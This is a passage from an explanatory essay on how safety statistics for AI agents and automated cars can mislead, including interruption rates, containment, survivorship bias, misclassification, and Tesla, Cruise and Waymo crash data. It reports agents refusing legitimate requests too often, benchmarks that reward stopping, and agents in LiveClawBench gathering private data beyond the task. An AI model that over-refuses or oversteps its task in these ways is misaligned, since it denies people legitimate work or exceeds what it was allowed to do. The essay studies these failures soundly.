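The interruption rate also depends on the unit being counted. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, where a turn is the stretch of work between two of the user's messages. If a session had 20 turns and interruptions were independent, about 85% of sessions would contain at least one. In that case, a company could truthfully report either that users let the agent work undisturbed in about 91% of turns or that they step in during most sessions.

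The agent also stops on its own. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of those stops and asked for approval before acting in 11%. In both cases, it handed control to the user, as a careful assistant should.

Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Both changes together are better evidence of improvement than a fall in interventions alone, but they don't show whether the agent did less harm in the remaining sessions.

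Anthropic's study gives no figures for harm after an interruption, and they would be hard to produce from its data. For agents built by its customers, the company can't reliably link separate requests into a session or see whether a person later reviewed the work. It sees whole sessions in Claude Code, but privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading them, so Claude classified them. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people, so the amount of data is not the obstacle.

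Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 of the nearly one million actions in the sample. Most of them were presumably harmless, but a user who stops a run just after an irreversible action doesn't undo it.

Benchmarks don't fill this gap, because they usually end the run or simplify what follows when a person gets involved. Li and colleagues don't test what an agent does with the user's answer, leaving that to future work. In *ST-WebAgentBench*, a simulated user approves every request, so the agent never has to handle a refusal, and the test can't measure whether a person would approve something harmful by mistake.

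### Containment in customer service

Companies that use software agents to answer customers often track a *containment rate*, the share of conversations that end without a staff member taking over. This helps them plan how many staff to hire. When used to measure quality, however, it counts every handover to staff as a failure and every other ending as a success.

In an invented example, an agent handles 1,000 conversations and passes 200 to staff, for a containment rate of 80%. Of the other 800 customers, 650 get what they need, 100 give up and 50 leave with a wrong answer, such as the wrong deadline for a refund. The company then makes the option to speak to a person harder to find, and half of the 200 customers who would have reached staff give up instead. Containment rises to 90%, although the agent helps no more customers than before.

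The 50 wrong answers are the most worrying part, because those customers believe the agent and don't ask for a person. If the agent had been less confident and passed them to a person, the containment rate would have fallen to 75%, but the service would have been safer. *BARC-Bench* would score that handoff as a safe deferral.

An agent can also cause harm before it hands a conversation to a person. For example, it might cancel the wrong booking, which an employee then restores. To distinguish this from a routine escalation, the company would have to record what the agent did before the handover and how the customer's case ended. It would need the same follow-up for a sample of conversations that were never handed over, since customers who gave up will rarely report back.

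### Stopping can be the right answer

Counting every refusal or unfinished run against an agent would be unfair. An agent should refuse a request for a forged passport, and it should ask before deleting one of two files if it can't tell which is current. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks and regards stopping to ask as an important form of oversight.

But stopping can cause problems, as it does when a driverless car stops in the road, and a safety score that ignores those problems rewards agents for stopping too often. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 24 of the 40 benchmarks it classified measure only safety, which leaves them open to this problem. It also found that different benchmarks can rank the same agents in contradictory orders.

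*EpiSEM-Bench* shows why readers need to see both how often an agent takes prohibited actions and how much legitimate work it completes. When agents had all the evidence they needed, GPT-6-Luna took a prohibited action in 3.0% of tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 4.0%, which makes GPT-6-Luna look safer. But GPT-6-Luna completed only 51.0% of the legitimate work, compared with 66.3% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Both took about six prohibited actions for every 100 legitimate completions. This ratio is rough, because in real use it would depend on how often dangerous situations arise, but a company with a fixed amount of work might find little difference in safety between the two.

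The ratio can't replace the two rates, because an agent that does twice as much useful work with the same ratio also does twice as much harm, and some harms are too serious for any amount of useful work to offset.

Combining everything into one score hides even more. *LiveClawBench* (2026) uses a safety score that rewards completing the task and deducts points for unsafe side effects. GLM-5.1 scored 59.5 out of 100, and Kimi-K2.7-Code, the most capable model on the main tasks, scored 51.3. Those totals don't show whether Kimi finished less of the work or did more damage. *LiveClawBench* also examined the unsafe runs and found that capable agents often did too much, for example by gathering private information that the task didn't require. The safety set has only 12 cases, so one or two bad runs could account for much of the gap.

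Developers' own reports now include some results for both harmful and legitimate requests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model in July 2026, covers malicious use of coding and computer-use agents as well as prompt injection. The Claude Sonnet 5 card, published a month earlier, reports that in tests of Claude Code on cybersecurity tasks, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused legitimate requests more often. Reporting only the first result would have made the change look like a pure gain in safety.

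Too many stops can also make people less careful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent normally asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, and that users who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Some turn off every permission prompt, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, so many were still watching. But a test in which the agent always asks first and the user always reads the question would miss any harm that happens after people tire of answering.

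## Which failures never reach the record?

Someone left out most of the failures missing from the rates so far, such as a crash after a takeover or harm in an interrupted run. Other failures are missing from the data before the analyst receives it. *Survivorship bias* is the error of studying only the cases that lasted long enough, or went well enough, to leave a record. It usually makes a system look safer than it is.

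### The planes that came back

In the popular story, American officers in the Second World War wanted to armour bombers where the returning planes had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the places without holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Wald's own account, a set of technical memoranda from 1943 called *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, contains no such scene. (W. Allen Wallis, who directed Wald's research group, did recall decades later that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits.)

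The memoranda show how to estimate what happened to the missing planes. In Wald's example, 400 planes go out and 380 return: 320 with no hits, 32 with one, 20 with two, four with three, two with four and two with five. Wald assumed that gunfire had brought down all 20 missing planes. In the simplest version, a plane survives each hit with the same probability, *q*. If the bullets had been harmless, 32/*q* planes would have come back with one hit, 20/*q*² with two, and so on. These must add up to the 80 planes that gunfire hit:

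32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

The solution is about 0.85, so roughly 15% of hits brought a plane down. An analyst who examined only the returning planes would find 102 hits, none of them fatal.

Wald then extended the method to separate parts of the plane. As a made-up example, suppose the engines take 20% of all hits but have only 10% of the holes in returning planes. The probability that a plane survives an engine hit is then 0.85 × 10/20, or about 43%, so an engine hit is nearly four times as likely as an average hit to bring the plane down.

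Wald's analysis depends on knowing that 400 planes took off. Without that number, he could not have known that gunfire hit 80 of them or solved the equation.

### Credit for time already survived

*Immortal time bias* can arise even when the file is complete. It occurs when an analysis credits a group with time that its members had to survive to join the group. This bias made surgery look safer than drugs in the invented trial described earlier.

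Suppose 100 businesses install a software agent, and each year 20% of those still using it have a serious incident and stop using it at the end of the year. Twenty stop after the first year. Of the 80 that continue, 16 have an incident in the second year.

An analyst compares long-term customers with those who left after a year. The long-term customers had 16 incidents in 160 years of use, or 10 per 100 years. Those who left had 20 incidents in 20 years of use, or 100 per 100 years. The agent appears to be ten times as safe for long-term customers, although the risk was 20% in both years.

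The mistake is including the long-term customers' first year. None of them could have had an incident that year, because any business that did would have left and been counted in the other group. Comparing the first year for all 100 businesses with the second year for the remaining 80 gives the correct rate of 20% for both years. The same error can affect any comparison of experienced users with people who tried a system and gave up.

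### Easy miles

People tend to use automation where it works well, so the hardest driving may never become part of its record. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated how much this helped Tesla's Autopilot. In Tesla's quarterly reports from July 2018 to March 2021, Autopilot's crash rate was on average 43% lower than the rate for manual driving with active safety features. Goodall adjusted this for the type of road in three steps:

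1. A study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, showed where people used the system. About 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, compared with 30% of manual miles.
2. A national study that recorded 3,500 drivers in their own cars found 386 fairly serious crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, which is 2.01 times as many.
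3. Goodall assumed that this ratio also held for Teslas, calculated separate freeway and non-freeway rates for each group, and recombined them using the national mix of 28% freeway miles and 72% other miles.

In the first quarter of 2021, for example, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. That implies about 22 on freeways and 45 on other roads, and weighting those rates by the national mix of road types gives a combined rate of 38.6. The manual rate rose only from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual drivers already used a mix of roads close to the national one. The adjustment therefore changed Autopilot's crash rate from 51% lower than the manual rate to 22% lower. Across all eleven quarters, the average difference fell from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot came out slightly worse than manual driving.

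Goodall also adjusted for age. In a survey of Tesla owners, only 0.7% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed American drivers, and drivers that young crash more than twice as often as average. Reweighting to the national age mix raised the crash rates by about 11%. Goodall had no separate age data for Autopilot users, so the adjustment barely affects the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, but it matters when someone compares Teslas with the average American car.

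The road adjustment depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01. Repeating the calculation with other ratios gives very different results:

| Crash rate on other roads ÷ rate on freeways | Where the ratio comes from | Autopilot compared with manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Airbag crashes in the national study | 47% fewer crashes |
| 1 | No difference between roads | 43% fewer |
| 2.01 | Goodall's choice | 10% fewer |
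| 2.33 | Break-even point | Equal |
| 3.5 | Manually driven Teslas in 2025 | About a third more |

The first ratio is unreliable because the national study recorded only about nine airbag crashes. The last comes from thousands of crashes in Tesla's data, but Tesla counts only limited-access roads as highways, so the ratio doesn't exactly match Goodall's broader category. Together, the ratios suggest that road type could explain most of Autopilot's lead in those years, and possibly all of it.

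Tesla's 2026 dashboard for European regulators is better because it compares crash rates on the same types of road. In 2025, highways made up 63% of FSD miles but 46% of manual miles. Matching the mix of roads removes part of this selection effect and reduces FSD's lead from 61% to 49%, which is still substantial.

Some selection may remain within each type of road. Tesla concedes that conditions it doesn't control for, such as weather, could influence when drivers switch FSD on. It says its fleet comparisons show associations, not "causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Koopman mentions reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare, which is also hard for people to drive in.

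This remaining selection effect could be large. Suppose a fifth of manual miles on a given road involve glare, snow or similar conditions, those miles are four times as dangerous as the rest, and nobody uses FSD in those conditions. Manual driving would then have 60% more crashes per mile than FSD even if FSD made no difference to safety. If that were true on every road, adjusting for it would shrink FSD's reduction in crash rate from 49% to about 18%.

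Selection can also make the software look less safe than it is. Koopman cites anecdotes about drunk people using FSD to drive them home, and those trips would be dangerous with or without it. Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities avoid part of the selection problem because drivers cannot skip difficult junctions. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 of these tests, but each was a single encounter with something like a traffic light or a roundabout, so they provide little evidence about rare crashes.

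### Crashes that destroy the evidence

Tesla learns of most serious crashes from data that the car sends automatically. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a summary of the agency's Autopilot investigation, explains that this works only if the car has a mobile signal and the crash hasn't damaged its antenna. NHTSA found that Tesla was "not aware of every crash involving Autopilot even for severe crashes". Its investigators found some crashes that Tesla's automatic reports had missed, but the summary doesn't give a number.

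Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla says it received no data because the damage was so severe. According to Senator Markey's office (2026), Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that mobile connectivity and damage to a vehicle's communication systems may affect its ability to capture certain events.

After a fatal crash in China, Tesla said it had "no way of knowing" whether Autopilot had been on because the damage prevented it from retrieving the data remotely, according to a document on the Oregon Legislature website. The car had also saved its data to a memory card, but getting the data examined took a lawsuit and an outside expert.

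The effect on a safety rate depends on which crashes go unrecorded. Suppose 1,000 crashes set off an airbag, ten of them kill someone, and half of the fatal ones destroy the car's transmitter. The company records 995 crashes, so its overall crash rate is 0.5% too low, but its fatal crash rate is 50% too low.

Tesla's point that it uses one data system for FSD and manual driving is a reasonable defence here, because if both groups lose the same share of crashes, the ratio between them stays correct. Lost data could explain all of FSD's 49% lead only if Tesla missed about half of FSD's major collisions while recording every manual one, which is hard to believe.

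Minor collisions provide another check on whether lost data is producing FSD's lead over manual driving. They seldom destroy an antenna, so if it were, the lead should be clearly larger for major collisions. It isn't: Tesla's dashboard shows 48% to 59% fewer minor collisions with FSD, depending on the type of road, and 40% to 69% fewer major ones. That is reassuring about crashes in general but not about the deadliest ones, which are too few to affect either figure much.

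Tesla could look for crashes missing from its data much as Wald accounted for lost planes. It knows which cars normally send data, so it could list those that suddenly stopped and check them against repair, insurance and police records. Most would probably be in a garage or an area without a signal, but the list should also include the wrecked cars.

Late crash reports make the most recent months look safer than they were. Electrek reports that NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's late reports, which Tesla attributed to a data collection fault it said it had since fixed. NHTSA also couldn't classify every crash it had on file. It reviewed 956 alleged Autopilot crashes and set aside 131 as indeterminate, including four fatal ones.

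### Products and versions that are gone

Sometimes a crash removes a whole company from later figures, as happened after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA and a follow-up report described the collision but left out the dragging. California's DMV said Cruise had shown its officials only the video up to the dragging, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that staff had tried to show the full video, but that internet problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly and nobody told them about the dragging.

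An analyst using the first report would have recorded a robotaxi hitting someone whom another driver had knocked into its path, but missed how the software made the incident worse. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and in 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA. General Motors then stopped funding the robotaxi business.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, show how much Cruise's exit changed the crash record. They read the reports that companies testing or running highly automated cars had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged that 159 of the crashes might have been serious enough for an ordinary person to report to the police, and 105 of those involved a car without a human driver. Waymo had 64 of the 105 and Cruise had the other 41. Cruise had 38 of its crashes in 2023, more than twice Waymo's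 count that year, and none in 2024, because it was no longer running driverless cars.

An average for driverless cars that starts in 2024 is therefore an average for Waymo. Waymo's 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles come to 1.3 per million. Cruise had announced about five million driverless miles by autumn 2023. If that was close to its final total, Cruise had about eight such crashes per million miles, and including them would raise the average by about half, to 1.9. That would still be less than half the rate for human drivers in Waymo's areas. But Cruise did most of its driving in San Francisco, so the gap between the two companies may partly reflect streets that are harder to drive.

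A count's start date can also exclude failures. An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Uber's programme later ended. NHTSA's crash-reporting order dates from 2021, so a count that starts with those reports leaves out both the death and Uber.

Old software is different, because there is often a good reason to leave it out. Someone buying a Tesla today will not be using the 2024 version of FSD, and including it could make the current one look worse than it is. Away from highways, FSD had 0.58 major collisions per million miles in the first ten months of 2024 and 0.34 in the same months of 2025. Pooling both years gives 0.38, only about 11% above the 2025 rate, because people drove far more miles with FSD in 2025. (On highways the rate rose slightly, which could be due to chance.)

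A company shouldn't drop versions because they had bad results and then report the average of those that remain. Suppose ten versions are equally safe, with an expected 10 crashes each in their first 10 million miles. By luck, five have 7 crashes and five have 13. If the company withdraws the five with 13 and reports only on the others, its crash rate will look 30% lower than it is. Withdrawing them may still be wise, since the company cannot tell bad luck from a fault. It can avoid the bias by judging the remaining versions only on miles driven after that decision.

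Outsiders can't make this comparison for Tesla. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that the company nearly always redacts the software version from its crash reports. Tesla files about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance crash reports, so for most of these crashes the public can't tell whether the software involved is still in use.

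A regulator deciding whether to approve the next version also needs to know how often the company's earlier versions turned out to be dangerous after people started using them, even if the current one is excellent.

### Miles that nobody publishes

Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven, just as Wald needed the number of planes that had taken off, but companies don't have to report their mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which carried out Teoh and colleagues' study, complains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that only Waymo provides its driverless mileage voluntarily. For the other companies, the institute says, it is "impossible to know how common it is for their vehicles to crash".

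Of the 159 crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered possibly serious enough to report to the police, 70 involved other companies. Another 25 involved Waymo cars with a human driver on board, and Waymo publishes mileage only for cars without one. That left 64 crashes, or 40%, for which the researchers could calculate a rate.

For the rest, the crash rate is very uncertain. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had ten of the 159 crashes. That would be ten crashes per million miles if its cars had driven one million miles, but only one if they had driven ten million. The first rate would be far worse than that of human drivers in the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, and the second far better. Reading the crash reports more carefully wouldn't narrow this range.

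If companies with good records are more willing to publish their mileage, the available rates make the industry look safer than it is. Cruise's rough figures are consistent with that, but one company is not much evidence. A company might also withhold its mileage to keep competitors from seeing how quickly it is growing, so withholding it does not prove a bad record. Teoh and colleagues warn only that Waymo's results may not apply to other companies.

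Missing mileage data can also make a company look worse than it is. Tesla accounts for 85% of the driver-assistance reports, but Lambert, a frequent critic of the company, accepts that its owners probably drive more miles with such systems than anyone else's. A company that doesn't publish its mileage has no good answer to a ranking by number of crashes. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* reports that Waymo, which already publishes its mileage, supports stronger reporting requirements, perhaps partly for this reason.

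However, mileage is only useful with a full count of crashes. Koopman notes a claim that Super Cruise, General Motors' driver-assistance system, has driven 700 million hands-free miles with no crashes in which it was at fault. Outsiders can't get the total number of crashes from this claim, because it excludes any attributed to the person behind the wheel or to another driver.

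## What if harm is recorded as something else?

A company, a police officer or a piece of software may record a harmful crash as a minor bump, as manual driving or as a success. Recording harm as no harm, or the reverse, is called *outcome misclassification*. Larger samples don't correct it, and it can make one of two equally safe systems look much safer than the other.

### What a faulty record does to a rate

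Sensitivity and specificity describe a safety record as well as a medical test. Here sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of harmful episodes that the record shows as harmful, and specificity (*Sp*) is the share of harmless episodes that it shows as harmless. If *p* is the true rate of harm, the observed rate p* is:

p* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

The first part is the harm that is correctly recorded, and the rest is false alarms. The table applies the formula to an invented comparison between 100,000 episodes handled by an AI system and 100,000 handled by people.

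| Quality of the record | True harms, AI and people | Recorded harms, AI and people | True ratio | Recorded ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% of the AI's harm and 90% of people's | 1,000 and 1,000 | 600 and 900 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Catches 90% on both sides | 500 and 1,000 | 450 and 900 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Catches 90% on both sides, with 1% false alarms | 500 and 1,000 | 1,445 and 1,890 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

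In the top row, the AI system and the people are equally safe, but the AI appears to cause a third less harm because more of its harm goes unrecorded. Epidemiologists call this *differential* misclassification, since the error rates differ between the groups.

If the record misses the same share of harm on both sides and contains no false alarms, both counts shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays correct. The difference between the counts still shrinks, so the AI system appears to prevent 450 harms instead of 500. False alarms pull the ratio towards 1 because they add almost the same number to each side. In the bottom row, an AI system that halves the harm appears to reduce it by only 24%. This error grows as harm gets rarer, because false alarms come from harmless episodes, and nearly all episodes are harmless.

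In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to run the formula backwards:

*p* = (p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

For the AI system in the bottom row, the correction gives (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.005, which is the true rate. The correction depends on accurate estimates of both error rates. An analyst who thought the false alarm rate was 1.5% instead of 1% would get a negative rate of harm, which is impossible. If there are no false alarms, the corrected rate is the observed rate divided by the sensitivity.

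### Airbags and tow trucks

Tesla's comparison of FSD with the average American vehicle uses two definitions of a serious crash. For its own cars, Tesla counts collisions that set off an airbag or another single-use restraint. For the average vehicle, it uses a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. It then divides the estimated number of vehicles in those crashes by the miles all American vehicles drive.

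Tesla says it considered two other federal sources. One covers only fatal crashes, and the other, the Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS), covers police-reported crashes of all kinds, about 72% of which caused only property damage in 2023. Tesla decided that tow-away crashes came closest in severity to its own major collisions.

In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office, relying on Reuters, objects that tow-away crashes include many less severe ones and that Tesla could have used a separate federal category for airbag deployments. The objection is strong because, although most crashes in the CRSS are minor, an analyst can select the ones in which an airbag went off. Waymo builds its airbag benchmarks from state police records in much the same way.

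The two sources also differ in whose damage they count. The federal estimate includes every vehicle in a tow-away crash, even one driven away with minor damage, while a Tesla reports only whether its own restraints deployed. Waymo's human benchmarks give an idea of how much this can matter. Human drivers have 1.61 crashes per million miles in which an airbag opens in any vehicle and 1.06 in which one opens in their own, so the wider definition counts about 50% more crashes for the same driving.

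Suppose that for every 100 cars whose own airbags go off, 200 cars are involved in a crash that ends with a tow. A fleet of Teslas as safe as the average vehicle would then appear to have half as many major collisions as average. Unreported crashes have the opposite effect, as Tesla points out, because they make the national rate too low. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 60% of property-damage crashes. But people probably report a larger share of the crashes that leave a car undriveable.

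Tesla also had no matching federal figures for minor collisions, or for highways and other roads separately. It estimated them by scaling the national tow-away rate with ratios from its own manually driven cars, so any error in that rate carries over into all the other national figures. The results showing FSD ahead of the US average for major collisions, minor collisions, highways and other roads therefore largely repeat one comparison.

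None of this affects the comparison within Tesla's own fleet, where the same airbag definition applies to both sides. But FSD had 49% fewer major collisions there on the same mix of roads, which falls well short of the claims that it is seven or ten times as safe as human driving.

### Tesla's revised crash counts

A company can also change its labels after publishing a rate. In January 2023, Tesla replaced the crash rates in all its earlier Autopilot safety reports. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compared the new figures with Internet Archive copies of the old ones.

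Tesla said in footnotes that it had found events in which no airbag or other restraint had deployed, events it had counted more than once, and invalid or duplicated mileage records. The crash rate with Autopilot fell by only 3.6% on average. The change in individual quarters ranged from a fall of 10.8% to a rise of 12.7%.

The figures for driving without Autopilot are harder to explain. The old reports gave separate rates for manual driving with active safety features (an average of 48.7 crashes per 100 million miles) and without them (an average of 69.7). The revised reports merged the two categories. The combined rate should lie between the old ones, probably close to the lower one, because automatic emergency braking turns on at the start of every drive. In a study of cars brought in for servicing, 93% of front crash prevention systems were on.

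Instead, the combined rate was higher than both of the old rates in eight of the eleven quarters, which an average of the two could not be unless the underlying counts also changed. In the other three quarters, it was so close to the rate without safety features that only 1% to 14% of the miles could have been driven with them.

The revision made Autopilot look much safer. Before it, Autopilot's crash rate for the first quarter of 2021 was 51% below that of manual driving with active safety features. After it, the rate was 79% below that of all driving without Autopilot. The average gap over the eleven quarters grew from 43% to about 62%.

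Removing duplicates and crashes without airbags can only reduce a crash count, so those corrections can't explain why the manual rate came out so high. Removing duplicated miles could raise the rate. Tesla may also define "active safety features" so that most driving falls outside the category, or it may have left out some crashes and miles. Goodall considers these possibilities and concludes that it's impossible to tell from the published figures which is right. The drop in crashes with Autopilot doesn't prove manipulation, since a company that finds double-counted crashes ought to remove them. Tesla's more recent FSD figures avoid this problem with the manual rate by listing manual driving with active safety separately.

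### Sorting 2,450 robotaxi crashes

Companies that test or run automated cars file their own crash reports with NHTSA, and their reporting habits differ. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows how much those habits can distort a comparison. Jang collected 2,450 crashes from the federal files for 2021 to August 2026 and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the written descriptions into the crash types that the CRSS uses for human drivers. The two sources overlap only for 2021 to 2024, which leaves 828 crashes for comparison.

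The paper compares the mix of crash types and makes no claim about how often the cars crash, so it doesn't need mileage data and can include companies that don't publish any.

Jang first removed 83 reports in which the company had not verified that the automation was engaged, and later removed another 174 crashes because their descriptions indicated that it was off. Jang had instructed the language model to check whether the system was engaged at first contact, so some of the 174 may be crashes in which a safety driver took over just before impact. Teoh and colleagues counted such crashes against the automation. The difference hardly affects Jang's main results, which cover cars with nobody on board to take over, but anyone who reused the 2,450 crashes to judge supervised cars could miss some of the most informative ones.

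Companies also record driverless cars differently in the files. When nobody is at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Of the 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 marked "None", 455 involved a Waymo. Adding those with a remote operator brings the total to 576, of which 121 involved other companies. An analyst who counted only the crashes marked "None" would have unintentionally excluded Cruise.

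That would make driverless crashes look milder than they were. By Teoh and colleagues' counts, 17% of the crashes marked "None" were possibly serious enough to report to the police, compared with 37% of those marked as having only a remote operator. The figure for both groups combined is 22%.

### Towed cars and empty cars

Using tows to measure damage makes robotaxis look worse. In Jang's full set of crashes, only the automated car was towed in 791 cases, and only the other vehicle was towed in 159. If damage were the reason, the automated cars should have needed fewer tows, because they were usually standing still when they were hit. But a robotaxi with a misaligned sensor may be unable to drive itself home, and nobody is on board to drive it, so the company sends a truck for a car that a private owner would have driven away.

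Counting every tow as a sign of a serious crash raises the number of serious crashes from 384 to 1,052. It also creates strange patterns. Reversing crashes appear to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for robotaxis as for human drivers, and same-direction sideswipes appear about twice as common. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained, and the share of sideswipes fell to about a third of the human share.

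Robotaxis also often drive empty, which makes their crashes look milder. Among the serious driverless crashes that Jang compared with human ones, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of the human crashes. The automated car was empty in 87 of the 167 driverless crashes, and 14% of those injured someone, compared with 44% of the crashes in which it was occupied. Counting only occupied cars narrows the gap with human drivers from 37.5 to 21.8 percentage points, so empty cars account for about 42% of the original gap.

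Fleet towing may explain some of what remains. If the 167 crashes include some that qualified only because the company had the robotaxi towed, those are mostly harmless and lower the injury share. Robotaxis carrying a passenger may also drive different routes or at different times of day.

Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the question. Someone estimating the effect of robotaxis on a city can reasonably count injuries avoided because a seat was empty, though Teoh and colleagues add that this benefit could shrink or reverse if empty robotaxis add to traffic. An estimate of how well the software avoids violent crashes should adjust for the empty seats.

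### Differences that survive

Jang accepted a difference only if it held under five definitions of a serious or reportable crash, under both definitions of "driverless", and after reweighting the human crashes to match where robotaxis drive. Two differences met these conditions. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large among driverless crashes as among human ones. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large.

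The single-vehicle result is more secure than the one for turning crashes. The federal files include enough structured information to check the language model's classifications, and it correctly identified all 59 single-vehicle crashes. It also misclassified some others as single-vehicle, and correcting for this lowers the top of the range from 0.56 to 0.48. The files don't record which way the vehicles were heading, so Jang could not check the turning crashes directly. A cautious test that counted every crash involving a left turn or a U-turn in that category still favoured the automated cars in most comparisons, but not after the human crashes were reweighted.

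A type of crash can make up a small share of the total and still have a high rate. If robotaxis had very many rear-end crashes, for example, every other type would make up a smaller share. Waymo's crash rates, calculated from its mileage, rule this out for its own cars. Through June 2026, they had two single-vehicle crashes with an injury, where human drivers would have had about 72. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 for human drivers.

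The automated cars also seldom ran into the vehicle ahead. Jang found that in serious rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, because every two-car rear-end crash has one striking driver and one struck driver. The comparison would make robotaxis look safer than they are if they braked so abruptly that other drivers kept hitting them. Teoh and colleagues' figures make that unlikely for Waymo, whose cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human drivers, although the confidence interval barely includes no difference.

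Jang got this result by using the areas of contact that companies mark on the federal form, because the language model could not reliably tell which vehicle had hit the other. The model recognised only seven of the 26 crashes in which the contact areas showed the automated car striking the other vehicle. The share of crashes in which the automated car struck the other vehicle fell from 10.7% to 4.1%.

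According to Jang, the model drifts towards the operators' point of view because they write the descriptions, even when it is instructed to consider only the geometry of the contact. The instructions may have contributed, because they ruled out considering fault but also defined a "struck" car partly as one that was "lawfully-proceeding", which invites a judgement about who was in the right. Either way, the error favours the company that wrote the report. Human drivers don't get this advantage in the CRSS, because police officers write those reports.

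### Would a reasonable person have called the police?

Companies must report robotaxi bumps that most private drivers would never report. Comparing all of these bumps with police records would apply a wider definition of a crash to the AI system than to human drivers, which is the reverse of the airbag problem. Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the reports.

The three researchers reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then removed about a quarter because the car was off the public road, a person had been driving manually for some time, or there was no real crash. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no costly sensors and no company name on its side. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. Two of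 the researchers had to agree on each case, and all three discussed those where this did not happen.

The 159 crashes counted as reportable consisted of 80 clear cases and 79 uncertain ones. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles on roads other than freeways, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

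The difference depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes were too minor to be reportable, but that judgement would have to be very wrong to erase it. Waymo would have matched human drivers at about 203 reportable crashes. To reach that number, 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes that the researchers judged too minor would have had to be reportable.

Records of police involvement provide a check on the count of reportable crashes. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered reportable, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest. The last group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 counted as reportable. Teoh and colleagues nevertheless take the percentages as a sign that their count is, if anything, too high. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless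 crashes, police were involved in about 83 of them, and the reduction becomes 59% instead of 68%. Even 59% may be too low, since police might attend a stranded robotaxi when they would leave two private drivers to exchange details.

Jang's language model applied a written version of the same test to the same kind of crashes and classified 26.8% of them as reportable or possibly reportable. Teoh and colleagues had classified 21.6% that way. If the increase applied evenly to Waymo, the reduction would be about 61%.

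Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Streetsblog's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes the police hear about.

Teoh and colleagues' tables support that suspicion. Human drivers in the San Francisco area had 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles, about half the 4.63 in Phoenix, yet their injury crash rates were similar, at 1.27 and 1.33. Police records in the San Francisco area therefore seem to include far fewer minor crashes. This may be partly because California's threshold for reporting damage is $1,000 and Arizona's is $300. When the comparison covers only crashes with injuries, San Francisco is no longer an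 exception, as Waymo's rate is about 76% lower than the human rate there and 81% lower in Phoenix.

Empty cars don't explain the overall result either. Six of the 31 crashes of empty Waymos involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes of occupied ones. If crashes of empty cars had involved such an injury as often as crashes of occupied ones, Waymo's rate of crashes with a known or possible injury would be about 66% lower than human drivers', instead of 75%.

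### Waymo's own count

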